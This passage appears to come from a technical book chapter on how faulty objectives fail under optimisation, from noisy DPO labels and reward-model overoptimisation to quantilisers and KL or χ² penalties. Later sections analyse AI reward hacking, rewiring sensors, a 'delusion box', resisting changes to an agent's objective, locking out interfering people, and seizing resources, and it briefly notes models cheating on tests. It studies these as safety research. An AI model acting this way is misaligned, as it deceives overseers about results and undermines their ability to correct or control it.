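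If a developer knows the error rate, they can correct for it. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this corrected training loss:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

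Suppose the model's loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is reversed, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The corrected loss is −0.54 for a right label and 2.80 for a reversed one. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.13, the loss on clean data. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

The guide suggests that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 39%. The formula also uses one error rate for every comparison, but according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Other methods need less knowledge of the error rate. According to the survey in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026),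 some are designed for a range of possible data distributions, and others filter out comparisons that look mislabelled.

Noisy labels can hurt ordinary DPO, but methods designed to resist noise can do worse than ordinary DPO when the labels are clean. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 877 with clean labels, 729 with low noise and 400 with high noise. On a task in which language models wrote reward functions for allocating health workers, ordinary DPO trained on clean labels had a win rate of 55%, compared with 40% and 35% for two robust methods. A developer should therefore estimate how noisy the labels are before choosing a method.

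The usual test is to corrupt the labels deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes swapping the two answers in each pair with a probability of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30%, using the same random seed for every method so that they all train on the same corrupted data. This compares the methods fairly, but it spreads errors evenly over easy and hard prompts, so it probably understates the difficulty of real data.

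Systematic errors in labels can do less harm than random ones if they preserve the order of the options. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded judgements. When it shifted the grades systematically, average accuracy on a standard test stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Random errors lowered accuracy gradually. An annotator who is equally generous to every answer still ranks them correctly, but one who consistently favours longer answers will get some rankings wrong, and collecting more labels from that annotator won't correct the bias.

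### A moving goal

Active inference did much better than reinforcement learning on the frozen lake when the Frisbee and the hole swapped places. Sajid, Ball and colleagues also ran the same agents with a fixed goal, which shows how much of the gap came from the swaps. These are average scores out of 100 over 200 runs, with swaps at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451 in the moving version:

| Agent | Fixed goal | Moving goal |
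|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

After the first swap, the reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes to recover, while the active inference agent took one. The comparison favoured active inference because only that agent's model explicitly included both possible arrangements of the lake. Its 18 hidden states combined nine positions with two possible Frisbee locations.

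The Bayesian reinforcement learning agent also had beliefs about both squares, but it stored them as running counts of where it had found the reward. An agent that starts with one count for each square and then finds the Frisbee on the same square 100 times needs 100 failures there before its estimated probability for that square falls to one half. This explains why the agent took longer to recover after each successive swap. Q-learning, which doesn't keep these counts, adapted somewhat faster. The experiment doesn't show how either kind of agent would respond if the Frisbee moved to a square that neither model allowed for.

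Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, ran a fairer comparison. Their agents had to find food, water and sleep on a 10 by 10 grid, in locations that depended on a hidden season. The season had a 5% chance of changing at each step, and a hill in the middle of the grid showed the current one. An agent died if it went too long without any one of the three resources, and the limits ranged from 20 to 25 steps. Every agent knew there were four seasons and how often they changed, but had to learn where the resources were in each. All the agents searched up to nine steps ahead.

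The reinforcement learning agents were Bayes-adaptive, meaning they treated their own uncertainty as part of the state and planned for what they would learn. One version also had a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. The active inference agents used either sophisticated inference or the researchers' extension of it, Sophisticated Learning. The extension also simulates how each plan would change the agent's model, and it can revise beliefs about the past. For example, after finding food in an unknown season, the agent often went to the hill, learned the season, and worked out when food would return to the place where it had found it.

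| Agent | Steps survived at trial 20 | Steps survived at trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Learning | 27.42 | 40.78 |
| Sophisticated inference | 24.80 | 37.68 |
| Bayes-adaptive | 26.18 | 30.31 |
| Bayes-adaptive with bonus | 24.85 | 27.61 |

These averages come from 2,000 runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. By trial 40, Sophisticated Learning survived 35% longer than the Bayes-adaptive agent and 8% longer than sophisticated inference, which eventually caught up. The bonus for unfamiliar places made the Bayes-adaptive agent perform worse, because the bonus was no larger for the hill than for any other unvisited square.

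The Bayes-adaptive agents did slightly better in the first five trials, when visits to the hill took time away from finding food. They also outperformed sophisticated inference in a separate test where the agents knew all the locations from the start. Information gain therefore helped when there was something to learn and otherwise hurt performance. This fits Wei's account of information gain as a substitute for foresight, since a Bayes-adaptive agent that looks only nine steps ahead places no value on knowledge that becomes useful on the tenth.

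Hodson and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the task to suit Sophisticated Learning. Sophisticated Learning also differed from the Bayes-adaptive agents in both its objective and its ability to revise beliefs about the past, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Even on this task, it often failed to find the best policy. If an agent linked a resource to the wrong season early on, it could keep returning to an empty square and die before it had seen enough to correct the mistake.

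## Testing the specification when the objective is wrong

Errors in the objective get worse as an agent optimises harder, whereas random errors average out. The parcel robot's scanner reward correctly scores almost everything colleagues do with parcels, but it incorrectly scores photocopied labels, which colleagues hardly ever make. An auditor who checked a thousand ordinary scans might find no mistakes, yet a robot trained on the reward might still produce only photocopies.

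### Goodhart's law

The auditor's average weights each outcome by how often ordinary behaviour leads to it. Optimisation shifts those weights towards outcomes the reward overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss four ways this happens, using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest is regressional. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. An output with proxy score $x$ then has an expected true reward of

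$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\, x$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, an output that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average, but a higher score still means a better output.

In extremal cases, the relation between proxy and true reward doesn't hold outside the range where anyone checked it. For example, longer answers may be better within the ordinary range of lengths, but not at ten times the usual length. In causal cases, the proxy and the true reward are correlated, but neither causes the other. Carrying a parcel to the desk leads to both a delivery and a scan, but a robot that gets the scan some other way doesn't deliver anything. In adversarial cases, the agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

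### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of texts and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

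They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, has a model write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setting (this $\beta$ is not the preference strength). Both curves rise, peak and fall. With best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

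Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warned that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also doubted that their models were capable of adversarial manipulation and thought the curves might not hold for models that were. METR and AISI have found current models cheating on tests, so this second concern may now apply.

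Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind when GPT-4 judges quality.

Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback as training proceeds. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but the gains shrink with each round.

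Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no method can raise the expected true reward by more than

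$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the logarithm is 8.7, so a KL budget above 8.7 nats doesn't raise the limit and only gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by 12%. A developer who collects more data should therefore increase the budget only slightly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. These results rule out fast growth but hardly distinguish between the two slow forms. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better by a clearer margin. The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers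 rather than training a policy, and have yet to repeat the test with human labels.

A designer can run a similar check on any reward by periodically scoring the agent with a measure not used in training. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure falls, training has gone too far. The check finds only faults that the second measure doesn't share. For example, a camera that recognises parcels would expose the photocopying robot, but another barcode scanner would not.

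### Combining a base-model prior with a reward

Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base-model prior and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The best policy, which Korbak and colleagues identified as a Bayesian posterior, is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for $\pi_0$ and substituting it into the objective gives

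$$J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

In active inference terms, $\pi^*$ is a preference prior and the training minimises risk. The factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ converts the reward into a prior in the usual way, with a preference strength of $1/\lambda$, and $\pi_0$ adds what the base model has learned about which texts are normal. People who train chat assistants this way are already using a reward and a prior together.

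Korbak and colleagues point out that this view separates two kinds of failure. The target $\pi^*$ may be wrong, or training may not reach it. If the target is wrong, training that gets closer to it makes the result worse.

Suppose a base model gives a good answer 70% of the time, a mediocre one 29.9% of the time, and an exploit 0.1% of the time. An exploit is a worthless answer that the reward overrates. The faulty reward scores the three at 1, 0 and 10. Among the base model's own answers, the correlation between this reward and the true one, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 otherwise, is 0.81. The optimal policies are:

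| | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| λ = 5 | 73.6% | 25.7% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| λ = 2 | 72.1% | 18.7% | 9.3% | 0.35 |
| λ = 1 | 7.9% | 1.2% | 90.9% | 5.98 |

As $\lambda$ falls, the share of good answers rises, peaks at 74.9% when $\lambda$ is about 2.9, and then collapses, like the gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. If the reward had scored the exploit at 0, setting $\lambda$ to 1 would have given 86% good answers, and setting it to 0.2 would have given 99.7%. Mis-scoring one answer in a thousand therefore prevents most of the possible improvement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the reward ranks two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to a worse one that the base model produces 2% of the time.

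The example also shows why $\lambda$ is hard to set in advance. The exploit overtakes the good answer at $\lambda = 1.37$, a value that depends on how rare the exploit is and how much the reward overrates it. A designer who knew both of these could correct the reward instead of tuning $\lambda$.

### Quantilisers

Quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues used against corrupted rewards, can also combine a reward with a base distribution, but it uses the reward only to rank outcomes. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her version, in which the agent sorts a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, by expected utility and picks from the top fraction $q$.

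In the example, the top 10% consists of the exploit (0.1%) and good answers (9.9%), so the quantiliser gives an exploit 1% of the time and a good answer otherwise. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.37 nats. The policy at $\lambda = 2$ has almost the same divergence but gives an exploit 9.3% of the time. Two policies can therefore have the same KL divergence from the base model and differ greatly in how often they exploit the reward.

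The size of the error does not affect the quantiliser. If the faulty reward scored the exploit at 100 instead of 10, KL-penalised training at $\lambda = 5$ would produce exploits almost every time, while the quantiliser would still produce them 1% of the time. In general, a quantiliser makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution.

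This cap also limits the benefit. If only 0.5% of the base model's answers were good, a 10% quantiliser would give good answers 5% of the time. Reducing $q$ to 0.1% to be more selective would leave only the exploit. MIRI also mentions repetition as a problem. Over 100 independent answers, the base model has a 10% chance of giving at least one exploit, and the 10% quantiliser has a 63% chance.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, adds that the guarantee holds only when there is a limit to how far the reward can underestimate an action. If the reward may be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. He tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over.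 Quantilisers did better than ordinary agents on all three tasks, but they did clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with $q = 1\%$, and somewhat worse on the other two. Carey's quantilisers learned from a limited set of recorded attempts and only approximated the ideal version, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For any such reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

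Suppose the base model's chance of producing an answer that scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. Raising that chance to $10/t$ adds about 10 or more to the expected reward, since such answers score at least $t$. The change increases the KL divergence from the base model by 0.08 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and by 0.00015 nats for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the increase would be about 10 nats for either $t$. With the heavy tail, the policy can therefore get a huge proxy reward from a tiny share of extremely overrated answers while the rest stay the same, so the true reward hardly improves. The formula for $\pi^*$ also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$.

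Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing $\lambda$ raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the models overrated. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and added only about 0.02 to the expected reward. These results are reassuring for those two models, but light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues do not expect the errors to be independent of quality.

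They note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. If the designer in the example capped every score at 1, exploits would never exceed 0.14% of answers, however small $\lambda$ was. The cap works so well in this example because no good answer deserves a score above 1. Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that constraining Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance, keeps the reward from inflating without limit if the reward's tail meets certain conditions. The optimal policy then multiplies the base probabilities by a power of the reward instead of an exponential, so extreme scores have less influence.

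### Situations without precedent

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to the base model, which only imitates the people whose behaviour the designer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the difference between the model and those people matters most in new situations. A careful imitator that has never seen people in a given situation can't rule out that they would do something strange there, and an agent trained on a reward can exploit that uncertainty.

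Suppose an imitator is trained on years of colleagues delivering parcels, but never after a fire drill. It assigns nearly all its probability to the hypothesis that they would deliver as usual after a drill, and one part in a thousand to the hypothesis that they would photocopy labels from then on. The training data fit both hypotheses equally well. A robot is penalized for actions to which the imitator assigns low probability. If it photocopies a label after the first drill, the penalty is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. The imitator then updates on that action and assigns high probability to more photocopies, so the robot can keep making them with almost no further penalty. If the prior instead gave each photocopy a fixed probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for 100 of them would be 690 nats.

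Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. After an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the length of a program that describes the reward, the event and a few other details. This bound doesn't depend on how safely people behaved before. More training data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the increase is extremely slow.

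Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect using Mixtral, an open language model, as the base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. When allowed to diverge from the base model by 20 nats over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence occurred at the start, when the agent established the silence. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. Another language model preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. At equal total budgets, empty replies were no less frequent in longer conversations, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the average per word.

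The experiment used only a few training runs, and it produced bad teaching, not a disaster. It confirms that a base model can easily fall into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't test the idealised imitator or the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple.

As a remedy, Cohen et al. propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis the imitator still considers plausible. If the colleagues would never photocopy a label after a drill under one of those hypotheses, the imitator gives photocopying a probability of zero, and the agent cannot do it under any finite KL budget. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

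### Penalising the states an agent visits

For agents that take many steps, small changes in action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated insulin pump with a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore recommends penalising the difference in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, and measuring it by

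$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the frequencies under the new policy and the base policy. Squaring makes this measure much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare events that become common. The policy at $\lambda = 2$ and the quantiliser had nearly equal KL divergences, but their $\chi^2$ divergences are 8.4 and 0.5.

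The paper proves a lower bound on the change in true reward that depends on the proxy's gain, the $\chi^2$ divergence, and the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. In the example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.02 at $\lambda = 2$, which matches the actual gain. At $\lambda = 1$ it allows a loss of up to 0.63, and the actual loss is 0.62. To use the bound, a designer has to estimate the correlation, which takes some reliable measurements of the true reward.

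The researchers compared penalties in five environments. These are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat model | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| KL, actions only | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
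| χ², states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 16.9 | 9.2 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up far worse than its base policy. The new penalty's advantage was clearest in glucose control and tomato watering. The chat model writes one answer and stops, so states and actions are equivalent. Only the switch from KL to $\chi^2$ could matter there, and it made little difference. The table uses the best penalty weight for each method, chosen by true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure. However, the $\chi^2$ penalty tended to work over a wider range of weights.

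The method gives little protection against an error in situations that the base policy often visits, and it discourages good behaviour that the base policy never shows.

### Finding the error before training

Penalties limit how far an agent can exploit a faulty reward, but they don't fix it. Developers often try to correct a reward by having experts check a sample of the base model's outputs. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of outputs, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time.

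Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose checking outputs that training might make common. They consider all rewards within a certain distance of the current one and the model that training on each would produce. They weight each output by the highest probability that any of those models assigns it. In practice, they train a model on the faulty reward, sample from it, and keep its rarer outputs more often.

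In a simplified case, suppose 100 different exploits together make up 0.1% of the base model's outputs. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even 70,000 expert labels on ordinary outputs would leave several exploits uncorrected at least 95% of the time. With the new sampling method, about 1,540 labels would correct all of them at least 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that each label corrects only its own output, so an expert who noticed a pattern could do better. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user), corrections based on the new samples reduced reward hacking, while corrections based on ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the current one, which the researchers say one typically can't verify.

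### What a wrong preference prior does

A preference prior over observations can contain the same error as a reward. For example, if neither the reward nor the prior covers collisions, and the agent's model doesn't include them, the agent will ignore collisions under either specification.

Reward functions and preference priors differ when the model includes an outcome that the designer forgot to score. A reward function usually gives that outcome 0, while a preference prior gives it a probability of zero or whatever small number the software uses instead. Suppose the robot's $C$ gives 0.95 to a parcel on the desk, about 0.05 to a lost one, and 0.001 to anything else, and someone asks the robot to hand over a parcel in the corridor. A plan certain to end that way has a risk of 6.9, and a plan certain to lose the parcel has a risk of 3.0, so the robot chooses to lose it. A robot that maximises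 reward would be indifferent, which is also wrong but less so. The low default is an advantage when the forgotten outcome is harmful, such as knocking someone down the stairs.

Very small probabilities in $C$ can also decide which route the robot takes. Suppose route 1 always delivers the parcel but leads to a collision on 2% of trips, and the designer wants $C$ to make collisions very unlikely. If $C$ gives collisions a probability of one in a million, the risk is 0.23 for route 1 and 0.32 for the route with the faulty door, so the robot takes route 1. If the probability is one in a trillion, the risk of route 1 rises to 0.50 and the robot takes the route with the faulty door. Few designers would have a firm view about which probability to choose. A penalty in a reward function is also hard to choose, but it at least directly sets how many lost parcels a collision is worth.

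A soft prior has a different fault, which is that its less favoured outcomes are still part of the target. This is why the parcel robot went to the faulty door. If a robot could produce any mixture of outcomes and its $C$ assigned collisions a probability of 1%, it would minimise risk by causing a collision on one trip in a hundred. A language model trained with a KL penalty has a milder version of this fault. At $\lambda = 5$, the best policy gives mediocre answers a quarter of the time, even though the model could always give good ones.

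Making $C$ harder removes that fault but strengthens the effect of any error. The faulty reward discussed earlier scores a good answer at 1, a mediocre one at 0 and an exploit at 10. Converting it directly into a preference prior gives the exploit a probability of 77% at a strength of 0.2 and 99.98% at a strength of 1. The corresponding probabilities under KL-penalised training, with $\lambda$ at 5 and 1, were 0.6% and 91%. The whole difference comes from the base model's estimate that exploits are rare, so expressing a faulty objective as a distribution offers little protection in itself.

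There is little experimental evidence on whether wrong priors do more or less harm than equally wrong rewards. In the closest comparison, Sajid, Ball and colleagues left the Frisbee out of the objective in the frozen-lake task, and all the agents failed alike. They tested only one omission, on a lake where moves almost always worked. No published study appears to have put the same error into a reward and the matching prior, given both agents the same model and planner, and increased the strength of optimisation. Such a test would need plans with uncertain outcomes, an exploit that neither objective rules out, and a separate measure of what the designer wanted.

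## What each choice means for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, including systems capable enough to interfere with their own objectives or resist correction. Researchers have claimed that preference priors and objectives inferred from people both have safety advantages. One way to check these claims is to work out what the parcel robot would do if it had a few extra abilities.

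### Tampering with rewards and sensors

A reward reaches an agent through a physical process. In the parcel robot's case, a scanner beeps and a program turns the beep into a 1. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent could interfere with this process. It could tamper with the reward function, by rewriting the program or influencing the feedback that trains it, or with the function's inputs, by controlling what the scanner reports. Either becomes an instrumental goal, a means to reward, if the agent can do it and it raises the reward the agent observes. Photocopying a label is a simple form of input tampering. A more capable robot might rewire the scanner to beep constantly.

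Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied such shortcuts with idealised agents. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which it can program to replace its observations with any it chooses. An agent that maximises reward has the box show it a reward of 1 forever. It starts doing this no later than when its confidence that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is its average reward without the box. For a robot that earns 0.9 per trip, that is 91%. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations also uses the box, and an agent that seeks correct predictions programs it to output something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because the box hides the world from it. Ring and Orseau did not prove all of these results rigorously.

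An active inference agent has something in common with both the goal seeker and the knowledge seeker. Suppose the parcel robot can take route 1 as usual, leave the parcel in the mail room and rewire the scanner, or do both. The scanner is right 90% of the time unless the robot rewires it, and $C$ gives the preferred outcome a probability of 0.95:

| Objective | Route 1 | Rewire only | Route 1 and rewire |
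|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a beep | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a parcel on the desk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $C$ over beeps (expected free energy) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $C$ over the parcel's location (expected free energy) | 0.38 | 3.00 | 0.05 |

A robot that minimizes expected free energy under a prior over beeps has the same reason to rewire the scanner as one that maximizes a reward for beeps. Information gain would prevent the rewiring only if a genuine scan gave the robot at least 0.3 nats of information, and on route 1 it gives none.

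Preferences over states help because the robot's model predicts that rewiring the scanner leaves the parcel in the mail room, so rewiring alone scores badly. Hibbard (2011) proposed this remedy for agents that maximise utility in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first infers a model of the world, then calculates utility from the model's states. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight, based on what he believes about them. He gives two examples but no general proof. He notes that the designer has to describe the parcel before the agent has learned its model, and that the agent fails if nothing in the model matches the description. A robot that learned its model from scanner readings alone might conclude that photocopying a label moves the parcel to the desk.

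One problem remains in the bottom row of the table, where the robot with preferences over states delivers the parcel but also rewires the scanner, because a scanner that always beeps has no ambiguity. A robot rewarded for deliveries gains nothing by rewiring it. The designer could prevent this by including a working scanner in $C$, but only if they anticipated the problem. Whether a robot rewires the scanner without delivering depends more on whether the objective covers observations or states than on whether it is a reward or a prior.

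An agent that isn't sure where its reward comes from may also have a reason to tamper. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that thinks its reward could be either what the sensor reports or how satisfied its operators are. Suppose the parcel robot gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. Rewiring earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while honest work earns 0.9 under both. Trying the rewiring once loses 0.4 on average, but if it works, the robot gains 0.1 on every later trip, so trying it increases expected total reward if the robot expects more than eight further trips. An active inference agent has an extra reason to try, because the result would give it 0.69 nats of information. A pessimistic agent, which values each plan by the worst hypothesis it finds plausible, would keep delivering parcels.

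Everitt, Hutter and colleagues examine agents that have no incentive to tamper with their reward function because they judge every future by the one they have now. If the robot considers installing a program that awards 1 for doing nothing, it scores that future with its current program, finds no deliveries to reward, and keeps the program it has. Hibbard similarly proves, under some common assumptions, that agents will not choose to change their utility functions. An active inference agent that plans with a fixed $C$ has the same protection. Unfortunately, the same reasoning can lead an agent to oppose changes its designer wants to make.

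### Power and caution

An agent that has secured a perfect reward can still lose it if someone switches the agent off. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case where the environment can alter the agent's code, the best reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This is an extreme form of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as resources, control and staying in operation.

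*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) suggests that active inference agents would be more careful. It describes their drive to minimise surprise as a kind of "natural" risk aversion, because they try to keep their model of the world stable and predictable. But an agent can make the world predictable by controlling it. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a powerful text predictor that seizes resources to ensure that it receives only easily predictable inputs.

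Some alignment researchers go further and equate instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. An agent that adds up expected free energy over a long future can lower the total by forecasting further ahead and carrying out its plans more reliably. Computing power and control over its surroundings help with both, whatever $C$ contains. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from a biological version of this idea, in which an organism must stay within a narrow range of acceptable states. Wen expects his agents to develop strategies to preserve themselves and bargain for resources.

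Which side is right about the parcel robot depends on how strong its preferences are. Suppose colleagues stop the robot in the corridor to ask questions, which makes 10% of its deliveries fail, and it could prevent this by locking the corridor door. A robot that maximises a reward for deliveries locks the door, since that raises its expected reward from 0.9 to 1. Counting only risk, a robot that matches $C$ behaves as follows:

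| $C$ for "delivered" | Risk, door open | Risk, door locked | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Leave it open |
| 0.993 | 0.18 | 0.01 | Lock it |

The robot switches when $C$ gives delivery a probability of about 0.96. As with the faulty door, a soft prior's target includes some failures, so the robot tolerates some interference. But if colleagues stopped it on 40% of trips, the robot with the softer prior would also lock the door. Minimising surprise therefore doesn't make an agent cautious in general, and a designer who strengthens its commitment to the task also makes it less tolerant of people who get in the way.

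Philosophers have questioned how much instrumental convergence predicts under any specification. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea but says we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that even if power may make an agent's goals easier to realise, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power. Controlling the whole building would help the parcel robot deliver parcels, but a robot that only compares two routes will never try to take control. This objection is more reassuring about today's simple planners than about systems that search widely for ways to complete a task.

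### Preferences in plain language

Advocates of active inference also claim that it makes agents easier to inspect. Leventov and plex (2022), in *Free Energy Principle*, report an argument that it favours explicit, separate and therefore more interpretable representations of beliefs. The parcel robot's $C$ is easy to read because it is only two numbers. But Wen, who supports active inference, says this advantage disappears in complex environments, where numeric preference matrices are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network.

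Wen proposes writing the agent's whole model in natural language and having a large language model reason with it. The tables $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ become sentences. One example preference is to keep solutions simple while passing every test case. Human values sit at the top of a hierarchy of agents. Each agent passes preferences to the agents below it, and error reports go up the hierarchy. Wen argues that people could then read an agent's preferences, and that an error in one agent could not spread without approval from a higher level.

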